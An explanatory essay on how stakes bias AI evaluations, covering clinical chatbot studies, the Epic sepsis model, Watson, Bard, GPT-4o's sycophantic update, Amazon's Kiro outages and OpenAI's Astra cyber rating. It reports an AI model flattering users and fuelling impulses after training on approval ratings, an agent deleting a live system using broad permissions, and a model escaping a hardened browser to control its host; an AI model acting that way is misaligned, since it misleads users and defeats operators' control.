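AI has no equivalent of the Clearinghouse, which covers many products that both their makers and outsiders have tested. There is one well-documented dispute, over OpenEvidence, an American company whose chatbot answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. In the summer of 2026, three research groups compared the chatbot with general-purpose models.

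Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), at the hospital group NYU Langone Health, finished a first version of their study in December, and *Nature Medicine* published it the following June. Feng, Patel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion within weeks in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). The third test, NOHARM, came from ARISE, a research network that includes Stanford doctors. Palmer described all three tests in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (2026).

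| | NYU | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the questions | Two public tests, and questions doctors had put to NYU's in-house version of GPT | Questions doctors had put to OpenEvidence, and one public test | Real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists |
| OpenEvidence's part | None | Supplied its users' questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors who rated answers | Gave access to its software |
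| Result | General models did better | OpenEvidence did better | Clinical tools made fewer severe errors than general models |

#### The NYU study

The researchers' first version relied on two public tests. OpenAI made one of them, HealthBench, and an OpenAI model did the grading. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that this would favour OpenAI's model, which was among the best performers. The reviewer also pointed out that the general models might have been trained on the public questions and their answers.

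In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of models from three companies and added 100 questions from NYU's own doctors. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, and OpenEvidence averaged 3.24. All twelve physicians put the general models ahead of the clinical tools.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It said that the research team had asked for access to its software to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the paper's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal required. He declined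 to say more.

The authors submitted the study to the journal on 1 December 2025, more than six months before it was published, so the publication date is weak evidence of what prompted it. The order of events would be informative only if we knew when the request for access was made. Even if the allegation is true, blind scoring by twelve physicians would have limited the authors' influence on the ratings. They could still have influenced the choice of questions. OpenEvidence complained that they hadn't explained how they chose the questions, and the full set isn't public.

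#### The study with the company's data

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence contacted Jean Feng's group about another comparison. The company was heavily involved in the work, as the resulting paper discloses, but none of the authors had ties to it. They planned the analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which.

The 149 participating physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini each won about as often as they lost, while GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points.

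OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to get those 149, a completion rate of 1.2%, and people who answer a company's email may not be typical. About half of the raters already had an OpenEvidence account. These account holders favoured its answers on accuracy by 34 points, compared with 23 among physicians without an account. They weren't told which answers were OpenEvidence's, but they may have recognized the style or grown used to it. They may also have become users because they already liked that kind of answer. Physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence's answers, so loyal users don't explain the whole result.

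#### What the disagreement can and can't show

In both studies, the questions came from doctors' use of one kind of system, and that kind of system performed better. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may send OpenEvidence the questions it is good at. Oermann told Palmer that his colleagues' questions to GPT were short, while those in Feng's study were much longer. The source of the questions could have produced each team's result without any cheating.

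The source of the questions can't be the only reason, because both teams also used HealthBench. On those questions, physicians in Feng's study still preferred OpenEvidence, by 14 points on accuracy, while NYU's panel of AI graders preferred the general models. The use of AI graders could explain the difference, but Feng's results make that less likely. When Feng's team had the general models grade the same answers as the physicians, GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own, but the AI graders mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best. The two teams also used different versions of some of the models and gave them the questions in different ways.

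The two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much anyone's stake affected the results. They do show how little a reader can learn from a disclosure. Knowing that the company supplied the questions is a good reason to examine them closely, but it isn't enough to determine whether the result is wrong, or by how much.

NOHARM, the only one of the three built mainly to measure safety, makes the company's version even harder to dismiss. Palmer reports that four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Most of these errors were critical omissions. The researchers had no tie to the companies, yet reached a conclusion the companies liked. The NYU study, by contrast, found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or invented facts, even though its physicians clearly preferred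 some answers to others, so a ranking by quality doesn't establish a ranking by safety.

### What companies did with the results

Interested parties can also be selective in how they cite evaluations they didn't carry out. After NOHARM appeared, OpenEvidence's rival Doximity boasted that it had outranked OpenEvidence, although the differences between the clinical tools were not statistically significant. OpenEvidence (2026) said in a press release on the same research that physicians had chosen it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. That finding measured popularity, because it came from a part of the study in which doctors could use whatever tool they liked.

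OpenEvidence was also inconsistent about tests. It had attacked the NYU team for using MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions, yet Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported in September that the company's latest model had scored 100% on it. The choice of test can greatly affect how this product ranks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) ranked it seventh of ten systems on standardized cases and first on real ones.

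Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) describes 1,315 side-by-side ratings from the company's own comparison, which favoured its product. In 67% of the ratings, physicians said their preferred answer was nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. A director who heard only which product won would overestimate the difference.

Companies also have some say in whether an independent evaluation happens. Clinical AI companies mostly didn't offer researchers automated access, so the NYU team had to type every question by hand. Daniel Nadler, who runs OpenEvidence, told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could be "very vocal" about how to do the testing properly. Some of his advice is sound, such as avoiding tests whose answers are public. Still, a company that can turn researchers away has some influence over the independent evidence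 about its product, as a developer does when it shelves a trial.

### The questions developers don't answer

The research so far compares answers to the same question, but an evaluator with a stake can also avoid the question. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked for such avoidance in 186 reports that developers published when they released AI models, and in 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Their study covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

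The researchers scored how much detail each source gave. A report got 0 if it mentioned no evaluation, 1 for a vague remark, 2 for a concrete result without much explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand what had been done. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

This comparison is skewed against the developers. The researchers found the outsiders' work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was in the sample because it evaluated bias. A developer's release report was included regardless and scored zero for each subject it left out. The scores also measure detail, so a detailed but badly designed evaluation could get a 3. Still, the scores establish that somebody who read only the developers' reports would learn very little about most of these harms.

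Some gaps in reporting have innocent causes, such as the shortage of good methods for measuring privacy risks. But developers used to report more on their environmental impact than they do now, which suggests that they could if they wanted to. The researchers interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models. One said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." Another said that evaluations often went ahead only if they helped to sell the product, affected business figures or were required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, and the researchers left out evaluations of more dramatic risks, such as help with biological weapons, where developers may behave differently.

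Outsiders can't fill every gap. Reuel and colleagues point out that only the developer knows where its training data came from, how much computing it used or what it paid its moderators. Similarly, someone from outside the insurer could check every letter the company had sent and still not know how many wrong deadlines the clerks had caught in the assistant's drafts.

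## At which steps of a safety evaluation can a stake change the result?

A safety evaluation involves many choices, and most have more than one reasonable option. Someone with a stake in the result can pick the favourable option each time and defend every pick.

In an invented example, a hospital wants an AI tool that summarizes patients' medical notes, and the doctor who persuaded the hospital to try the tool now has to evaluate it. She runs it on 1,000 notes, and her colleagues find an error in 40 of the summaries, or 4%. The hospital allows at most 2%, so the tool fails. But she had already made several choices before anyone counted an error, and she still has several more to make.

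### Before the test

She first decides whether the tool counts as high risk, which usually determines how much testing it gets. She could say no, because the tool only produces a draft and a doctor will read the full note before acting. That accurately describes the plan, but the hospital's usage logs, which record how often doctors open the note after reading the summary, would show whether they follow it. Officials in Canada make a similar judgement when their own answers set a system's risk level, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs made one when it classified its chatbots.

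Next she chooses the question. She can use files the hospital already has to check whether each summary agrees with its note. But the hospital needs to know whether patients come to harm when doctors rely on the summaries, and somebody would have to watch doctors using them to find that out.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that evaluators repeatedly make the mistake of starting with the data they have instead of the decision they need to make. Their main example is California's requirement that driverless car companies report how often their test cars' automated driving disengaged on public roads. A company that tests on quiet streets will probably report fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic, so a low count doesn't establish that its cars are safer. California's motor vehicle department never intended the reports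 to be used to compare companies.

The paper is an argument with a case study, so it can't establish how common the mistake is or whether a stake makes it more likely. A neutral evaluator in a hurry might use the same convenient data. To expose the substitution, the hospital needs a dated note, written before the test, that states which decision the test is supposed to inform.

She also has to choose the test cases. She might take typed notes from the past year, because old scanned ones are hard to read and would test the scanner as much as the tool. But the clinics with the tidiest typed notes may also have the simplest patients. If she keeps the full list of notes she could have used and her rule for choosing among them, someone else can draw a second sample and check whether the error rate holds.

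### Marking the results

Somebody has to decide which errors count. The doctor could reasonably count only those that might affect treatment, since a misspelled street name won't hurt anyone, but deciding which errors might affect treatment still takes judgment. The colleagues' original marks and each dated version of their marking guide would show whether an error was reclassified as minor only after the total looked too high.

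She could also question the pass mark. If doctors make mistakes in 5% of the summaries they write by hand, a tool with a 4% error rate would be an improvement. The doctors' error rate may well be a better standard than a round 2%. It is less convincing if she proposes it the week after the results arrive, which is the usual argument for fixing criteria in advance. The minutes of the meeting that set the pass mark would show whether her proposal or the results came first.

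Finally, she can exclude cases. Suppose 200 of the notes describe patients with long, complicated histories. She never intended the tool for such notes, so she removes them as out of scope, along with the 20 of the 40 errors they contain. The exclusion is fair if the tool will refuse such notes after launch. The live tool's settings and its log of processed notes would show whether it does.

The table shows what happens if she excludes the complex notes and then counts only the severe errors.

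| What she counts | Errors | Notes | Error rate | Verdict at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error in every note | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% | Fail |
| Every error, without the complex notes | 20 | 800 | 2.5% | Fail |
| Severe errors only, without the complex notes | 8 | 800 | 1.0% | Pass |

Two reasonable choices have turned a failure into a pass, and every number in the table is correct.

The complex notes had an error rate of 10% (20 in 200), four times the rate in the others. Leaving them out also removes the number of severe errors among them, which might have decided the matter. The severe error rate across all 1,000 notes could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of those 20 errors was severe, to 2.8%, if all of them were, and the reader of the final report can't tell where in that range it falls.

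Counting only severe errors also makes the 2% pass mark more lenient. A hospital that accepted 2% for errors of any kind would probably have demanded a lower rate for errors that could affect treatment. The measured rate could also owe something to luck, because it rests on only 8 errors in 800. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 2.0%, so even someone who accepts both choices should say that the tool only just passed.

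This evaluation has eight steps, counting the two after the marking. If each step had just two defensible options, there would be 2^8, or 256, ways to carry it out. For a tool near the pass mark, the verdict could depend on who made the choices.

### Reading the bad results and discounting them

The hospital could keep a champion from avoiding bad results by making her read all 40 errors, but two sets of experiments suggest that this wouldn't be enough to deal with her bias.

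In *Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Kramer and Maas, 2020), participants played managers who had recommended for or against an employee's promotion. They then rated the employee from a report with a range of performance measures. As in the earlier hiring experiments, those who had supported the employee gave higher ratings. But eye-tracking showed that both groups spent the same share of their attention on the favourable measures, and that this share was unrelated to the ratings they gave.

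*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about investment decisions. In three experiments, people whose own choice had failed looked for information just as even-handedly as people who had inherited the failure. But when they evaluated the information, they gave more credit to whatever favoured investing further, and this partly explained why they invested more. The researchers suggest that people can easily make sure they look at both sides, but may not notice that they are judging one side more harshly.

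The doctor might therefore read every error carefully and still call more of them minor than a colleague would, so letting her define a severe error is riskier than letting her do the reading. The experiments are less reassuring about the choice of test cases, because Kramer and Maas gave everyone the same report, whereas a champion may decide what goes into hers. An eye-tracker also records only where people look, which is a rough guide to what they think about.

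### Writing it up, and recording what goes wrong later

A summary could accurately begin, "The tool made severe errors in 1.0% of in-scope notes," but a director who read no further wouldn't learn about the other 32 errors. The full table of results, with each total and the number of notes it is based on, would reveal the omission if the directors received it with the summary.

Favourable wording is common in research on medical AI. In *Unravelling the Spin and Selective Reporting in Medical AI Research*, Yuan and Tan examined 423 studies from 2023 for "spin", which they define as distorting findings to make a tool seem more beneficial than it is. In 56% of the studies, the conclusions in the abstract focused selectively on statistically significant results. In 71%, the main text used strong phrases such as "clearly shows" about the tool's performance. And 24% made recommendations for clinical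 practice without testing the tool on outside data.

Some of those strong phrases may have been justified, and in most cases only one person did the coding. The percentages also don't compare researchers who had a stake in the tool with those who had none. They do show that the habit is widespread in the field, so an honest champion who imitates published papers might pick it up without any motive of her own.

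After launch, someone has to classify whatever goes wrong. Suppose a summary gives ten times the correct dose, and a nurse spots it before the patient gets the drug. The doctor could file this as a near miss, because nobody was hurt, or as a user error, because a colleague had copied the dose into the drug chart without checking the note. Both labels are accurate, but if the monthly safety report counts only tool errors that harmed a patient, it will omit this incident. To recover it, the hospital has to keep the nurse's own description alongside the category and record who chose that category.

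Lin and colleagues point out that the organization running a system often defines what counts as an incident and also holds the detailed logs an outsider would need to question that definition. They still don't think operators should be excluded. A crash count means little without the distance driven, and researchers could compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers only because the company's mileage, 7.14 million miles, was available.

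### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented real case involves a tool for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, built a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

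Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,500 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model sent alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

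#### What counted as sepsis, and when it began

Epic and the University of Michigan defined sepsis differently when they evaluated Epic's prediction tool. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's definition was closer to the clinical criteria that Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use.

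Epic's choice of billing codes was defensible, because every hospital has them and it is hard to say exactly when sepsis begins. But hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss cases. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the disagreement was about definitions. In his view, a hospital gains little from a model that predicts when its doctors will notice sepsis.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues then measured how much the timing mattered. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's scores they counted.

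| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient went home | 0.87 |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores from before clinicians first ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 |

An evaluator could report that the same sepsis model was either excellent or useless. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. Scores calculated after the prescription look accurate partly because the doctor already suspected sepsis.

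Part of the drop comes from having less information about a patient early in a stay. The researchers built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the AUC of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that the model did depend on what the doctors had already done.

#### Epic's reply

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes several objections Epic made to the 2021 study. The company called the test hypothetical because hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. It also said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ordinary doctors and nurses would need a higher one to avoid false alarms.

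Michigan Medicine had chosen the threshold of 6 for its own alerts, and it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The right threshold does depend on who gets the alerts. A higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more patients, and it couldn't have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, but it didn't say out of how many. The researchers had used the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, writing that it "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician". That wording is easy to misread, because the 183 are 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, most of whom got antibiotics on time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports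 that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed also got antibiotics on time, which leaves about 680 who didn't. The model therefore flagged 183 of roughly 870 patients whose treatment was late, or about a fifth, which is a much better result than the researchers' 7% suggests.

The company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Patient survival is a better test of the model than the accuracy of its scores. But the link doesn't prove that the model saved anyone, since a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts may improve its sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

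#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. Epic began work on it in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), so the Michigan study, published in June 2021, can't have prompted it.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. It was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. This time the results supported the developer's figures. The shared definition may have helped, but Epic had also rebuilt the model, and all four health systems had tuned it to their own patients.

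The evaluator's choices still make a large difference with the new version. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because the model is unreliable without one. They therefore excluded patients who had already developed sepsis by then. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, with the largest share at Michigan. The researchers set the threshold there so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. They reported the exclusions, so readers can calculate the lower figure themselves.

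The choice of sepsis definition can also change the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The model's AUC was 0.94 under a definition that follows Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the international consensus and 0.85 under the CDC's.

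Their results also show how the choice of test cases affects the score. About two thirds of the patients had gone home from the emergency department without being admitted. Under the consensus definition, the AUC was 0.92 for these patients but 0.75 for those admitted from it, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall AUC of 0.89 is high partly because the model can distinguish patients who are well enough to go home from those who aren't, which a doctor can usually do without help.

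*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of evaluating the same model. Researchers usually judge the model by each patient's highest score, which tests whether it ever raised the alarm. On 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a hospital network near Boston, that method gave an AUC of 0.86. But a nurse has to respond to each alert as it comes. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they also silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUC was 0.53.

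The 0.62 may be unusually low, since Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients and the two other 2026 studies found much smaller drops when they judged individual scores. But a hospital that buys the model because of a per-patient score still doesn't know how well it will work for its nurses.

### Independent evaluators inside the hospital

Michigan Medicine's own researchers tested Epic's model while the hospital was using it, so the 2021 study was an internal evaluation. Piatek notes in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that Singh headed the committee that oversaw AI at the hospital. His job was to know whether such tools worked, and the hospital had no product to sell.

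Because the researchers worked inside the hospital, where the model was already scoring patients as part of normal operations, they could compare its scores with the medical records without asking Epic to run anything. They also heard from the people who had to answer the alerts. Early in the pandemic, nurses at Michigan Medicine reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle, and the hospital paused them. Singh and his colleagues then checked 24 hospitals and found that daily alerts had risen by 43% even though the number of patients had fallen by 35%.

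The researchers had a possible stake too, since a striking criticism of a famous product can help an academic's career. But Singh discouraged people on Twitter from "dunking" on Epic and praised some of the company's other work. He and Andrew Wong were also among the researchers who tested the second version in 2026 and published results that matched Epic's.

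## What happened when companies assessed AI they had already committed to?

Michigan Medicine could publish a poor result for Epic's model without losing a sale. IBM, Google, OpenAI and Amazon have all had to assess products they sold or tools they had urged their own staff to use. Outsiders know about those assessments from leaked documents, press interviews and the companies' own statements. These sources can often show who wrote what and when, but rarely why anyone made a decision.

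### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM sold Watson for Oncology as software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, helped train it. By 2018 it had users in 230 hospitals. In June 2017 Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's Watson Health division, told the health news site STAT that doctors would revolt if she took it away.

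That month and the next, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the division's deputy chief health officer, gave its managers a much worse account in two presentations. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes the slides. IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations." In one, Watson suggested chemotherapy plus the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab can cause fatal bleeding, and its label warns doctors not to give it to patients with severe bleeding.

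Norden largely blamed the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on invented patients, using between 106 cases for ovarian cancer and 635 for lung cancer. Statisticians had no say in the number of cases. About two months before STAT's report, John Kelly, the senior vice president whose division included Watson, told an IBM event that Watson had taken in all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's historical patient data. The hospital explained that the training had started with real records in 2014. IBM then decided that invented cases modelled on the hospital's patients would work better, and the hospital added that old records reflect old standards of care.

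Norden also criticized the studies that IBM and its partner hospitals had published as evidence that Watson worked. The studies measured "concordance", or how often Watson recommended the same treatment as oncologists, and he wrote that IBM had designed them "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely." A plausible reason is that Watson had been trained to reproduce doctors' preferences, so agreement with doctors showed that the training had worked but not whether patients did any better. A Dutch company that was introducing Watson to hospitals told STAT it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking.

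Norden warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best" and could seriously damage the business. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because an executive wrote down a commercial reason not to test a medical product. But it was one man's advice, and STAT's account doesn't establish whether IBM turned down a study because of it.

Norden had judged the product harshly and told his colleagues, so neither self-deception nor silence on his part explains what happened. His criticism reached the division's management but went no further. DiSanzo may have given her interview before she saw the slides, the earliest of which date from 26 June, but Kelly was still saying in April 2018 that the product was "going fabulously."

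Norden may have had a stake of his own. In his slides, he suggested that working with Cota, a company that analysed cancer data, could help fix the system, and in August 2017 he left IBM for a job at Cota. STAT doesn't report when he first discussed the job. The customers' complaints are good evidence whether or not he had a stake. One doctor at a Florida hospital had told IBM that the hospital bought Watson for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

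IBM replied that it had kept improving the software and had issued 11 releases in the previous year. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the lung cancer recommendation came from a system test and that no real patient had received it. The documents support the charge that IBM kept praising the product after its own specialists had reported unsafe advice, but they don't mention any harm to patients.

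### Google's review of Bard

After the sudden success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022 and hurried to put similar AI into Google's products. One result was the chatbot Bard. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, ran the group that was supposed to uphold the company's AI principles. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, describes a meeting that December at which Gennai said some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness.

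One employee who tested Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that asked the company not to launch Bard.

In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

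The two accounts conflict on whether Gennai overruled her reviewers, but they agree that the reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and that Google launched it anyway. In Gennai's version, the final decision also lay with a group that included product and business leaders. Google's top management had already declared an emergency.

None of this proves that anyone misjudged the risk, because the leaders could have accepted every item on the list and still thought a limited launch worthwhile. Some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors. Similarly, the insurance manager can record her assistant's error rate honestly and still decide to keep it. But Google's reviewers had no power to enforce their verdict, and some of their colleagues felt that speaking up was risky. One former employee said that managers had discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected a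 performance review. The responsible AI team also lost at least three people in January's layoffs, but those cuts covered about 12,000 workers, so they are poor evidence of retaliation.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Its responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later.

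OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared users who had the update with users who didn't, the small group with the update seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them said the behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

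The company decided to launch because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

The favourable A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests also use this kind of rating. A model that has learned to win users' approval should therefore do well on these tests, whether or not its advice is good.

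OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let qualitative concerns block future releases even when the metrics look good. It didn't say who had argued for the launch or whether reputation or credit affected the decision. Even a team with no stake might have trusted the metrics over a few colleagues' unease. A stake could have made that unease easier to dismiss, but that is speculation.

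The account is itself a kind of self-assessment. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing the update, when admitting a mistake could do the company little further harm. But it also disclosed its own testers' doubts, which made the launch look worse and would have been hard for outsiders to discover. The episode complicates the choice of who should evaluate AI, because the people with the most hands-on experience were right when the apparently objective measurements were wrong.

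### Amazon's coding tools

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding tool, in July 2025. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leadership set a target of 80% weekly use and that managers closely tracked adoption. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, and Gizmodo reports that it steered its engineers away from rival tools that some of them preferred. A company that sells a tool and also pushes its own staff to use it has two reasons to hope the tool didn't cause an outage.

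#### The December outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes by itself the previous December, and that a 13-hour outage followed. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that Amazon's AI tools had the same broad permissions as human operators and that nobody had to review their changes.

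Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a role with the wrong access settings, and not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, used to track cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. It said it had since begun requiring peer review for access to live systems.

Both descriptions of the cause can be true, since somebody gave the tool too much access and the tool then used that access to do damage. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same change, but that doesn't show whether people would do so as often as AI agents. To find out, Amazon would have to compare serious incidents per thousand changes for AI agents and for engineers with the same permissions. An organization that records every such case as "user error" won't have the data to make that comparison.

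#### The March outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document staff prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the phrase before the meeting.

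Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon said the underlying fault was that its systems let a user's error spread too far. It also said that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its early claims.

The two versions don't show why the phrase was deleted, though the deletion looks damning. Someone may have checked the incidents and found that the phrase was wrong, or may have wanted to protect the AI programme. The edit history and the full list of incidents since the third quarter might settle it, and Amazon holds both.

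Amazon's internal assessment wasn't entirely favourable either. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of site infrastructure, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, according to documents CNBC obtained. He also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Treadwell planned to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, and that Amazon denies having such a rule.

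Public records can also be unfair to a company. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes outages in the shop and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon disputes this account, and the entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. A researcher counting incidents from the register would treat this one as settled.

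#### The targets

None of these reports establishes that the 80% target led an engineer to use an AI tool in the December or March outages. There is better evidence that staff felt watched. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had told employees their AI usage wouldn't count in performance reviews, but that several still believed managers were looking at it.

In May, Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI usage and began measuring how much AI-assisted code reaches customers, according to the Miami Herald. Treadwell told staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. The new measure is better because it rewards finished work, but as described, it doesn't track whether the code later breaks something.

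### When OpenAI rated its own model dangerous

Some companies have also published unwelcome assessments of their own AI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a model still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion only the night before.

The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had never rated a model above High.

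On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the higher rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Security experts also watched it break out of a hardened web browser and take control of the computer underneath.

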